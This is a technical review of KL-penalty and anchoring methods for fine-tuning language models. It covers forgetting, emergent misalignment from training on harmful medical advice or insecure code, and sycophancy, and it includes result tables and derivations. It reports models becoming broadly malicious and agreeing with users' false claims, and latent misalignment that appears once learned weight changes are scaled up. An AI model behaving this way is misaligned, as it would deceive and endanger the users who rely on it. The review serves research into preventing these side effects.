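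Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many different policies can solve a task equally well, and RL tends to find one close to the starting model. RL mostly strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas supervised data can train the model to give any correct answer, even one it would rarely give on its own. They prove that, with a reward of 1 or 0, RL converges to the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model among those that solve the task perfectly. The proof assumes that the available policies form a mathematically convenient family, which is generally not true of neural networks.

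They built a toy version so that they could train hundreds of models to convergence. They first trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, so that any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothing. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence on the digit images, the supervised and RL runs fell on one curve, and a quadratic fit gave the R² of 0.96. The same kind of fit gave 0.71 for the language models.

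The forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), was the best predictor. The reverse divergence, which RL penalties normally use, did nearly as well in the toy setting, with an R² of 0.93. R² was only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved, and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activations.

This correlation could have a common cause. A high learning rate, for example, might raise both forgetting and divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the labels directly. If the starting network spreads its answers for an even digit equally over 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, teaching it to answer 0 every time is correct but produces a reverse divergence of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Labels drawn equally from all five are just as correct and produce no divergence. For each image, they calculated the correct label distribution closest to the starting network's own output, which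 they called the oracle distribution, and used it for supervised training. The network then forgot less than it did after RL. At least in this toy setting, supervised training is evidently not destructive in itself if its targets are close to the model's original answers.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in larger models. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown. They then measured how much scores fell on the tasks left out of training, on competition maths and on two safety datasets. RL again caused far less forgetting. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered the other scores by 38.5 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged.

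However, the correlation between forgetting and forward KL divergence on the new task was only 0.52, so in a linear fit the divergence would explain about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. A smaller divergence sometimes came with more forgetting. A small Llama model trained on a larger model's answers to the knowledge questions had a divergence of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points on other tasks. The same model trained on its own earlier answers had a smaller divergence, 39.3, but lost 34.6 points.

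Comparisons across tasks can be even more misleading. A small Qwen model lost 14 points after supervised training on knowledge questions, with a divergence of 3.0, but less than one point after RL on Countdown, with a divergence of 34.9. Pooling tasks may explain part of the low correlation, since the same divergence need not correspond to the same loss in each task, but it cannot explain the reversal within the knowledge task.

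The correlation between divergence on the training material and forgetting can be positive or negative, depending on the documents. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained chat models on documents containing new facts, then tested their maths and instruction following. With synthetic news stories, larger divergence correlated with more forgetting (0.22 to 0.54). With biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.55.

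These studies mostly compare models after training. Tests of whether penalizing the divergence prevents forgetting have had modest results. Chen and colleagues ran RL with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. RL caused little forgetting even without the penalty, so there was little for the penalty to prevent.

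Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.1 to supervised fine-tuning, where there were more side effects to prevent, and got inconsistent results. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a maths score of 37.2 before training. With the penalty, it scored 36.2 rather than 23.9 after training on the news stories, but 28.2 rather than 29.7 after training on the biomedical documents. Low divergence on the new task is a mildly encouraging sign, but developers can't rely on penalizing divergence there to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged.

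### A small set of chosen prompts

A developer can instead measure the penalty on prompts where behaviour should stay the same. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works when such prompts are scarce. Its set of prompts was less than a quarter the size of the training data and did not thoroughly cover the situations in which side effects appeared. This restriction is realistic, because a developer who could list every such situation could train on all of them.

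In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a dataset of harmful medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to give bad advice only on medical questions, as a stand-in for any behaviour that is useful in one role and dangerous elsewhere. To protect the rest of the model's behaviour, they used about 300 samples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They compared seven methods.

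| Method | How it tries to protect behaviour |
|---|---|
| **Mixing** | Adds the samples to the training data, in some runs with extra weight |
| **KL penalty** | Penalizes divergence from the reference model on the samples |
| **Representation constraint** | Penalizes changes to the model's internal signals on the samples, at every layer |
| **Gradient projection** | Removes the part of each task update that lies along the samples' gradient |
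| **Direct preference optimization** | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers alongside the task |
| **O-LoRA** | Learns the task and the samples in separate low-rank corrections, kept orthogonal |
| **Safe LoRA** | Projects the LoRA correction onto a direction that separates the chat model from its base model |

Most of these methods have an adjustable strength. Azarbal and colleagues varied it and plotted the rate of bad medical advice against the rate of aligned answers to general questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, because the original Qwen model's answers never scored lower. A model trained with the ideal method would be in the top right corner, giving bad advice on every medical question and aligned answers to every general question.

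No method reached it. Simply mixing in the 300 samples slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight raised alignment but weakened the medical behaviour. The KL penalty and direct preference optimization gave the best trade-offs, and training longer with the KL penalty improved its trade-off. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the plot, and O-LoRA did so badly that the team left it out. Results varied little between runs.

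The second experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the assistant always agreed, and the data contained no sycophancy. The model improved at this task and at modular arithmetic, which was not in the data. It also began to confirm users' false statements about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, including in cases where it answered correctly when asked directly. This effect was strongest in mathematics.

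As protection, the team used examples in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities. The KL penalty and the representation constraint both looked promising, but gradient projection gave the most desirable combination of mathematical skill and honesty. This method subtracts from the task gradient g_T its component along the samples' gradient g_A:

$$g_T^{\perp}=g_T-\frac{g_T\cdot g_A}{\|g_A\|^2}\,g_A.$$

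To first order, a small step in the resulting direction doesn't change the loss on the samples. The error bars across six training runs were wide, so the ranking is uncertain. The team concluded that a simple KL penalty outperforms more sophisticated methods, which fits the medical experiment better than this one.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, by a separate team, also found that the KL penalty worked better than mixing in other data when training a model to give bad medical advice. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples, the model misbehaved on about 40 percent of general questions and gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical ones. When the researchers mixed in good advice from other fields, the model still became broadly misaligned even with bad medical advice making up only a sixth of the data. They had to cut that share to a twelfth to eliminate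 general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

They then used KL anchoring. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote an anchor prompt with a similar structure in another field, such as finance. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

Two further results make that success less secure. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also appeared to have no general misalignment, but showed it when the researchers scaled up the learned weight changes. These models had learned the broad behaviour, and the penalty had only kept it too weak for the test to detect. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not have this problem. The researchers also took a narrowly misaligned model, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data, and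 the model became broadly misaligned. A developer who anchors one round of fine-tuning may therefore need to anchor later rounds too.

### Why a KL penalty can beat mixing

Mixing and KL anchoring can use the same prompts, but they train the model toward different targets. Suppose an anchor prompt is a question about whether it is safe to combine two cleaning products. The reference model starts its answer with "No" 60 percent of the time, "Never" 30 percent and "Mixing" 10 percent, and all three lead to good advice. If the sample answer in the dataset starts with "Never", the supervised loss is lowest when the model starts with "Never" every time, so mixing starts to change the model even though its answers were already good.

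The gradients show the same difference. For the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, the gradient of the supervised loss is

$$\pi-e_y,$$

where e_y is 1 for the token in the sample and 0 for every other token. The gradient of a forward KL penalty is

$$\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the second gradient is zero while the first is not. The reverse penalty that Azarbal and colleagues used also has a zero gradient at that point. Mixing teaches the model particular answers, which it can memorize without keeping the rest of its behaviour. The KL penalty pulls the model back toward its earlier distribution only when training has moved it away.

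The sample answers do not need to be correct for a KL penalty to work. In the experiment with parallel examples from other fields, the researchers computed the penalty on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. They used the answers only as text on which to compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Adding the same incorrect answers to the training data would have taught the model to give them.

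A reader who commented on *Selective Generalization* was surprised by the size of the gap between the methods. The reader pointed out that if the sample answers came from the reference model, the KL penalty should be much like raising the proportion of those samples in the data. This is correct in the ideal case, because supervised training minimizes the forward KL divergence from its data to the model, so mixing in an unlimited supply of the reference model's answers is the same as adding a forward KL penalty. The reader also asked how harmless answers could make a model less aligned.

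Azarbal and colleagues replied that the answers had not come from the model, which is probably why the two methods differed. Mixing trained the model on the patterns of that particular dataset, while the KL penalty penalized departures from the reference model. They also acknowledged that the data, which consisted of pairs of preferred and rejected answers, included some preferred answers that were good only in comparison with the rejected ones. In an extra test, mixing in a more diverse safety dataset worked better. They agreed that repeating the experiment with answers sampled from the reference model would be valuable. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the KL penalty and how much from unsuitable sample answers.

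Related work on training answers gives the reply some support. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, trained Llama 3 8B on Python problems. Training on the dataset's solutions lowered scores on other tasks by 34.7 percent on average, while training on correct solutions that the model had written raised them by 3.1 percent. The drop also nearly disappeared when they used the dataset's solutions but omitted the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, so unfamiliar text seems to cause much of the drop.

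However, Chen and colleagues found heavy forgetting even when the training answers came from the starting model, as in the Llama run that lost 34.6 points. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting considerably. The two studies used different tasks and training settings. Both examined answers for the new task, and neither tested self-generated answers as anchors, so they make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

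### How far the protection reaches

The benefit of a small set of protective examples can be narrow. In the sycophancy experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about greatest common divisors. Azarbal and colleagues report that how similar the protective examples were in meaning to the test questions helped predict whether protection would work, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

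To study the effect in isolation, they built a toy model by training a small Gemma model to name the colour of a point in a square, given the point's coordinates and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The model learned the colour rules perfectly, including for words and points not seen in training. They then fine-tuned it on new colours for positive emotions only. It learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

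The team then tried to repair the damage by adding correct examples from one other category to the fine-tuning data. When they added 20 examples with a single trigger word, the model usually gave the right colours for that word but not for other words in its category. When the examples covered five words, accuracy within the category improved, and adding examples from some categories also improved accuracy in others.

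| Category that supplied the examples | Effect of adding them |
|---|---|
| **Random strings** | One string restores much of the accuracy on unseen strings |
| **Objects, foods, actions, animals** | More words needed, then other categories improve too |
| **Negative emotions** | Slow improvement within the category, and rarely any outside it |

Protection weakens as prompts become less like the added examples, which is why adding one food word does little to protect other foods. Prompts that resemble the new task are also harder to protect. Negative emotions are close in meaning to positive ones, so training that changes one presumably keeps pushing the other to change. Random strings are far from both.

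The toy model is limited evidence about KL anchoring. It tests mixing, which overfits to particular answers in a way that a KL penalty may not. The random strings also had a different colour rule to the other categories from the start, so their early recovery may not be due to distance alone. The reason for expecting protection to fade still applies to KL anchoring, because both methods affect prompts outside their samples only through shared weights.

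Yet about 300 general samples were enough for the KL penalty to reduce emergent misalignment on questions quite different from those samples. A likely reason is that this side effect is unusually broad. If training makes a model malicious in general, its answers will change on almost any prompt, including the anchors, and the penalty will discourage the change. A small set of anchors works less well against narrower side effects. Sycophancy about divisors, for example, can grow without much effect on answers about capital cities, so anchors about capital cities do little to stop it.

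This explanation depends on how uniform emergent misalignment is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that a prompt's closeness to the training data in the fine-tuned model's internal representations strongly predicts how misaligned the model is on that prompt. It presents this as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning converges on a common misalignment direction. If that is right, distant anchors will miss some of the worst behaviour, and developers should place anchors close to the training data. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern may differ under RL.

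Developers may be able to find vulnerable prompts before training. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterward. A developer could run a large pool of prompts through the original model, rank them by predicted risk and choose anchors from the riskiest.

Prompts that exercise skills the model learned after pretraining are good candidates for a small anchor set meant to prevent skill loss. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly damaged these skills, especially instruction following, maths and coding. The more a skill had improved after pretraining, the more it tended to decline during fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98 in three of their four models and 0.56 in the fourth.

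### A wide general sample

A developer who does not know where side effects will appear can draw anchor prompts from a broad range of user requests, but this can easily miss rare kinds of request. If one request in 1,000 concerns poisons, a random sample of 300 prompts has a 74 percent chance of containing none. With 3,000 prompts, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

Including a rare kind of prompt does not guarantee much protection, because the penalty is averaged over all the anchors and a large change on a few of them adds little to the average. Raising β would compensate, but it would also tighten the constraint on every other anchor. It is usually better to include more prompts from the areas where a change would do most harm, or to give those prompts extra weight, and to choose the rest at random.

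The parallel examples in the medical experiment are a compromise between a small set and a general sample. They came from other fields, but each had the structure of a training example. They therefore showed that the model could give a harmful answer to a medical question but not to a similar question about finance. To write such examples, the developer has to know where the intended change ends. A KL penalty measured on prompts where the behaviour is meant to change works against the training. Kaczér and colleagues found that as a KL penalty reduced general misalignment, the model also learned less of the behaviour in its training domain.

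## When the KL penalty blocks the intended change

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model receives their training data but may not know exactly what they want the model to learn, so it can't easily choose anchor prompts that don't interfere with the intended change. The simplest option is to compute the KL penalty on the training data itself. Kaczér and colleagues tested how much this interferes with that change, and compared the penalty with four other defences against emergent misalignment.

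### Harmful training data

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code from the original experiment. The other three paired harmless questions about law, medicine and security with subtly harmful answers written by Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each dataset had 6,000 examples, and they kept a tenth of them for testing.

Each trained model then answered eight general questions in three formats, and 30 held-out questions from its own field. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

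Harmful answers in the field the model is fine-tuned on are a proxy for the intended change. Few customers would want them, but they can be used to test whether a defence lets the model learn what is in the data without the behaviour spreading to other subjects.

| Defence | What it does during training |
|---|---|
| **KL penalty** | Penalizes divergence from the reference model on the training examples |
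| **Feature-space distance** | Penalizes changes to the model's internal signals, at every fifth layer |
| **Persona-vector steering** | Adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal signals, and removes it after training |
| **Inoculation prompting** | Tells the model in its instructions that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and drops the instruction after training |
| **Interleaved data** | Mixes ordinary helpful answers into the training data |

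The researchers found the "evil" direction by having the model answer questions under an evil instruction and under a helpful one, then taking the average difference between its activations. Steering and inoculation both rely on the idea that if something else already makes the model malicious during training, the weights need to change less to fit malicious answers. The malice should then disappear when the vector or instruction is removed.

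They chose the interleaved examples in several ways. The plainest was a random sample equal to 5 percent of the training data. For a more selective version, called Interleaving++, they first trained several misaligned models on the other harmful datasets. They then ranked each candidate example by

$$s=\frac{L_{\text{mis}}-L_{\text{ref}}}{L_{\text{ref}}+\varepsilon},$$

where L is the average loss per token on the example's answer, for the misaligned models and for the original one, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score means that the misaligned models find a good answer much less likely than the original model does. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the trained model's general answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered refusals out.

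The results on the medical data, as percentages of answers, were as follows.

| Defence | Misaligned general answers | Harmful medical answers | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 19.75 | 51.73 | 11.21 |
| **KL penalty, β = 0.1** | 1.58 | 35.77 | 0.54 |
| **Feature-space distance** | 20.21 | 51.27 | 11.08 |
| **Persona-vector steering** | 0.17 | 29.67 | 1.88 |
| **Inoculation prompting** | 9.75 | 52.47 | 4.75 |
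| **Random interleaving, 5 percent** | 4.42 | 52.00 | 13.33 |
| **Interleaving++, 5 percent** | 1.48 | 52.35 | 10.62 |

The KL penalty removed over 90 percent of the general misalignment, but the model also learned about a third less of the behaviour in its training data. The loss was greater in other training fields, where harmful answers fell from 51.60 to 25.69 percent for code, from 22.73 to 8.73 percent for law and from 16.83 to 6.57 percent for security.

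Interleaving++ prevented about as much misalignment as the KL penalty without weakening the medical behaviour. However, about one in ten general answers was still incoherent, roughly as many as with no defence, while the KL penalty almost eliminated incoherence. Fine-tuning had damaged both coherence and alignment. The KL penalty limited both kinds of damage because it restricts any change, whereas the researchers had selected the Interleaving++ examples only to counter misalignment. A developer using Interleaving++ also has to know the side effect well enough to produce models that show it.

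Persona-vector steering was the most effective at preventing misalignment, but on three of the four datasets it weakened the intended change even more than the KL penalty did. On the legal data, it cut harmful answers from 22.73 to 3.93 percent. Penalizing feature-space distance had almost no effect at any of five strengths from 0.01 to 1, so even the largest may have been too weak to test the method fairly.

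Only a narrow range of β is useful, as the table below shows. Each cell gives the percentage of general answers that are misaligned, followed by the percentage of answers in the training field that are harmful.

| β | Code | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4.01 / 51.60 | 19.75 / 51.73 |
| **0.01** | 1.08 / 52.50 | 15.38 / 53.43 |
| **0.03** | 0.54 / 50.23 | 10.25 / 52.53 |
| **0.1** | 0.38 / 25.69 | 1.58 / 35.77 |
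| **0.3** | 0.04 / 7.46 | 0.00 / 6.60 |
| **1** | 0.04 / 5.68 | 0.00 / 0.79 |

For code, β = 0.03 removed most of the general misalignment and preserved nearly all of the trained behaviour. For medicine, no tested value did both. A company serving thousands of customers would need a different β for each, and could find the right value only by testing for the side effect it wanted to prevent.

Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little. For the legal data at β = 0.1, the paper reports general misalignment of 2.21 percent in one place and 2.96 percent in another. The main contrast is much larger and appears on all four datasets and in a 32-billion-parameter model. In that model, the KL penalty cut general misalignment after medical training from 35.42 to 2.50 percent and harmful medical answers from 64.33 to 37.67 percent.

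Interleaving answers written by the original model worked particularly well at the larger size. With extra examples equal to 20 percent of the medical data, 2.25 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's general answers were misaligned and 0.40 percent were incoherent, while 61.96 percent of its medical answers were harmful. This is about as much protection as the KL penalty gave, with almost no loss of the trained behaviour. The smaller model benefited less, with 4.92 percent of its general answers misaligned and 12.71 percent incoherent.

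These results look more favourable to mixing than those of Azarbal and colleagues, who found that adding about 300 aligned samples did not help. Quantity doesn't explain the difference, since five percent of the data in the newer study is about 270 examples. The studies used different samples and models, and the earlier one counted answers with an alignment score below 80 as misaligned, while the newer one used a cutoff of 30. A method that removes the worst answers but leaves many mediocre ones would pass with a cutoff of 30 but fail with a cutoff of 80.

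### Harmless tasks

The same team tested whether each defence would obstruct customers fine-tuning on harmless tasks. The first task was OpSwap, an arithmetic task they wrote in which the usual symbols change meaning. In tier 0 the symbols are normal. In tier 1, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. By tier 3 all four symbols have new meanings, and 4 + 2 equals 2 because plus now means minus. The second task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third was RL on GSM8K school maths problems, using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

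| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | With KL penalty, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpSwap, tier 0** | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| **OpSwap, tier 1** | 0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| **OpSwap, tier 2** | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| **OpSwap, tier 3** | 0 | 37.7 | 0 |
| **Faroese questions** | 0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| **School maths, with RL** | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing measurable about the redefined symbols. With all the other defences, scores on the tiers that used those symbols were close to those from ordinary training. In tier 0, where the task agreed with what the model already knew, the model did better with the penalty than without it.

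The Faroese result shows that a model can learn a task under the penalty even from a starting score of zero. The score of 44.6 comes from one run, but five ordinary runs averaged 40.7 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so the penalty probably helped a little. One likely reason the two tasks differ is that a Faroese answer is a phrase copied from the passage. The original model may already give each word a fairly high probability, even if it rarely produces exactly the right phrase. In OpSwap, the original model gives a high probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, and it has to learn to give a different answer.

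In the RL experiment, the 3-point drop in accuracy at β = 0.1 is about as large as the variation between the three runs behind each figure. Stronger penalties clearly reduced accuracy, to 78.3 percent at β = 0.3 and to 61.3 percent, below the starting score, at β = 1. A correct answer earned up to 3.5 points more reward than a wrong one, so by the cost formula even β = 1 should allow an accuracy above 90 percent. The penalty seems to have hindered training more than it changed which policy was optimal, perhaps because the model trained on only 1,000 problems, once each.

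Persona-vector steering failed in the RL experiment. Accuracy was 66.0 percent with a weak vector, no better than before training, and 38.3 percent with a strong one. When a vector makes the model behave badly, the model produces few good answers for RL to reinforce. Inoculation prompting and interleaved data did not hurt accuracy, which was 91.0 percent with inoculation prompting and 91.3 percent with 5 percent interleaving.

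### The highest probability the penalty allows

A short calculation shows how strongly a KL penalty can hold back one surprising token. Suppose that the reference model gives the correct answer token a probability of p, and that fine-tuning raises it to q. With a reverse KL penalty, and at the lowest KL cost of that change, the loss on this token is

$$-\ln q+\beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right].$$

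The first term falls as q rises, while the penalty grows once q exceeds p. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best attainable q:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{\beta q}.$$

This equation has no simple closed solution, but a computer solves it easily.

| β | Highest q if p is one in ten thousand | Highest q if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| **0.03** | Over 0.999 | Over 0.999 |
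| **0.1** | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| **0.3** | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| **1** | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The penalty does almost no harm at β = 0.03 but severe harm at 0.3. Harmful code also falls sharply over this range.

The calculation does not fully explain the zeros in OpSwap. An answer there involves up to three rewriting steps, so suppose it contains three surprising tokens. If the reference model gives each token a probability of one in ten thousand, the fine-tuned model gets all three right with a probability of 0.89³, or 0.70. If the reference model gives each token a probability of one in a billion, the result is 0.48³, or 0.11. Ordinary training scored between 30 and 38 percent, so we would expect 21 to 27 percent in the first case and about 3 or 4 percent in the second.

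A forward KL penalty would make the zeros even harder to explain. The best attainable probability is then

$$q=\frac{1+\beta p}{1+\beta},$$

which at β = 0.1 is about 0.91 however rare the token was.

The cause may be how the software adds up the penalty. Programs usually average the supervised loss over the tokens of an answer. If a program averages that loss but sums the KL divergence, an answer of 50 tokens has an effective β of 5 instead of 0.1. The highest attainable probability for a token that starts at one in ten thousand then falls to about 0.03, and three such tokens in a row become almost impossible. Summing would also fit the Faroese result, because those answers are short.

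The paper doesn't state the direction of its KL divergence or how it combines it across tokens, so this explanation is only a possibility. Training may also have stopped before reaching the optimum, since the model made a single pass through the data. Both details are worth checking in the team's published code before reusing β = 0.1, because the same value can be a mild penalty in one program and a prohibitive one in another.

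### Long RL runs and weak starting models

In RL, a KL penalty strong enough to preserve performance may also stop all progress. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *ARMOR* while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems. Without a penalty, the model's scores on a set of competition problems rose and then fell, even as it kept improving on the training problems. The reward came from checking the final answer, so a faulty reward model could not have caused the drop.

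They restarted training from the peak with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The reference model was the peak checkpoint, so the penalty did not pull the model back toward its weaker original state. (When they used the original model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.) Values up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1, performance neither declined nor improved.

Huang and colleagues blame the reverse direction of the penalty. Raising β greatly reduced the reverse divergence, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly. This suggests that the model was dropping some of the reference model's ways of solving problems and concentrating on the rest, which a reverse penalty barely discourages. Their explanation is plausible, but the direction of the penalty can't be the only cause. Their main runs used the K3 estimator in the loss, where its gradient is that of a forward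 divergence at each token, and they got the same pattern with another estimator, K2.

Their remedy, ARMOR, replaces the penalty with examples. For each problem, the group of answers used for an update includes one correct answer from the reference model, which reminds the model of solutions that worked before. The update itself treats the data as coming from a mixture of the two models,

$$\alpha\,\pi+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}},$$

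which permits larger steps on tokens that the reference model considers likely. With this method, scores on the competition problems kept rising where the ordinary run declined.

ARMOR preserves correct solutions to the training problems but does not directly limit changes elsewhere. It also skips any problem for which it finds no correct answer from the reference model. ARMOR therefore can't teach a skill that the reference model lacks completely until training on other problems has improved the model and the developer has updated the reference.

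A theoretical study explains why a weak starting model makes the KL penalty more harmful. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, treat planning as finding a path through a network of states. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, for example, each arrangement of the blocks is a state and each legal move leads to another. The model gets a reward of 1 if its whole path is valid and 0 otherwise. They prove that training with a KL penalty settles where each next step k either has zero probability or satisfies

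$$q(k)\propto q_{\text{ref}}(k)\,e^{v(k)/\beta}.$$

Here v(k) is the probability that the step will be part of a valid path, given how the model currently behaves. The proof assumes that the model's choice depends only on its current state and its goal.

The formula looks like the usual optimum, but a correct step now has little value if the model will probably make a mistake later, so training raises that step's probability less. Suppose the only good next step has a probability of 1 percent in the reference model, and β is 0.2. If the model always completes the path after that step, training can raise the step's probability to about 60 percent. If the model completes the path only one time in five, the probability stays below 3 percent.

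The theory was tested with a one-layer model and a network of 100 states. Without a KL penalty, the model reached perfect accuracy on its training problems but eventually gave only one path for each, and its accuracy on new problems began to fall. Stronger penalties preserved more variety in its paths but lowered training accuracy. The theory is therefore a reason to use a penalty when the starting model is already competent, and to avoid one when the developer wants to teach it something mostly new.

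In OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), RL from human feedback lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks. Increasing the KL coefficient did not fully repair these losses, but mixing pretraining text into the RL updates did. A likely reason is that the penalty applied to the RL prompts, which were mostly requests to an assistant, while pretraining text covers a far wider range of language.

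### Removing the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL term. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *PrAg-PO* that three successors to GRPO (DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO) all omit it because it may keep the model too close to its starting point. The GSPO recipe in the *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's widely used training library, sets the KL coefficient β to zero.

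The benefit of removing the KL penalty is less clear than this practice suggests. Lu and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO, using a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, and with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. DAPO scored higher on maths for all three models, by 1.1 to 6.6 points averaged over questions. But their version of DAPO also changes how far a single update can move the model, so the gain may be unrelated to the penalty.

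In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with and without a KL penalty, keeping everything else the same, and tested both models on three sets of competition problems. The model trained without the penalty reached clearly higher rewards in training but did slightly worse on the test problems. It solved 25.8 percent at the first attempt, compared with 26.6 percent for the model trained with the penalty. With 256 attempts, it solved 70.1 percent, compared with 71.4 percent. The higher training rewards did not improve test scores, though the slight drop may be noise, since scores on individual benchmarks varied by several points between repeated evaluations.

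Without the penalty, nothing directly limits how far the model diverges from the reference model. This may be acceptable in a short RL run, because RL often causes little forgetting, but maths scores don't measure whether the model has picked up new habits in conversation. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* showed that using a penalty early in training doesn't necessarily protect the model after the penalty is removed.

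### Weakening the penalty where the model is uncertain

Instead of weakening the penalty everywhere, a developer can weaken it only where the reference model is unsure. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, multiply the penalty on each token by a power of the reference model's certainty:

$$c(h)^k\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)},\qquad c(h)=\frac{H_{\max}-H(h)}{H_{\max}}.$$

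Here a is the next token, h is the text before it, and H(h) is the entropy of the reference model's prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The exponent k controls how quickly the penalty fades as certainty falls. With k = 10, a token position with certainty 0.99 keeps 90 percent of the normal penalty, and one with certainty 0.8 keeps 11 percent.

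The idea came from a small experiment in which an 85-million-parameter model learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and was then trained with RL to add eight-digit numbers. Most of the written steps stayed the same. The outcome depended on a few critical tokens where the model had to handle the extra digit and tended to continue as if the number were shorter. A mistake on any of these tokens always made the final answer wrong. The model was noticeably less certain at these points than elsewhere.

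The model learned eight-digit addition much better with the weighted penalty than with the ordinary one. Its probability of choosing correctly at two of the critical tokens rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, but kept falling back toward its original level under the ordinary one. The advantage held over a wide range of k. But the evidence so far comes from one very small model on one artificial task.

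Certainty weighting would not solve the OpSwap problem. The reference model is confident in answers that are wrong under the new rules, so the penalty on the token that needs to change would stay close to full strength. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with overconfidence.

The method also removes protection at positions where the reference model assigns substantial probability to several continuations. Many of these positions matter for side effects. For example, the first word of an answer to a personal question is often uncertain, and it can determine whether the rest is kind or cruel.

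Lee and colleagues use a related method to encourage varied solutions. They keep the reverse KL penalty but multiply the reference model's probabilities by a factor greater than one where the model in training is uncertain, which reduces the penalty for passing through those points. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the model trained this way solved 28.4 percent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 26.6 percent under ordinary GRPO. On one benchmark, it also used proof by contradiction in 3.3 percent of its correct solutions, up from 0.8 percent. Like certainty weighting, the method loosens the constraint wherever there is uncertainty, whether or not the developer wants a change there.

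### Replacing the fixed reference with corrected answers

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu et al., 2026) drops the fixed comparison with the reference model. Instead, the reference model receives the question and the answer written by the model in training, with an instruction to correct any errors and copy everything else word for word. If the corrected answer earns a higher reward than the original, the model trains on it as a supervised example. Otherwise the correction has no effect. The method therefore barely constrains good answers, even ones the reference model would have been unlikely to write.

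Researchers compared three versions of RL on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for conversation and for programming. With no constraint, the reward rose at first and then collapsed. With an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence from the original model both levelled off. With corrected answers, both kept rising. The conditions suited this new method, because the researchers deliberately chose a high learning rate at which runs with a default KL penalty began to collapse. They then tuned the penalty's strength to give the ordinary version a fair balance.

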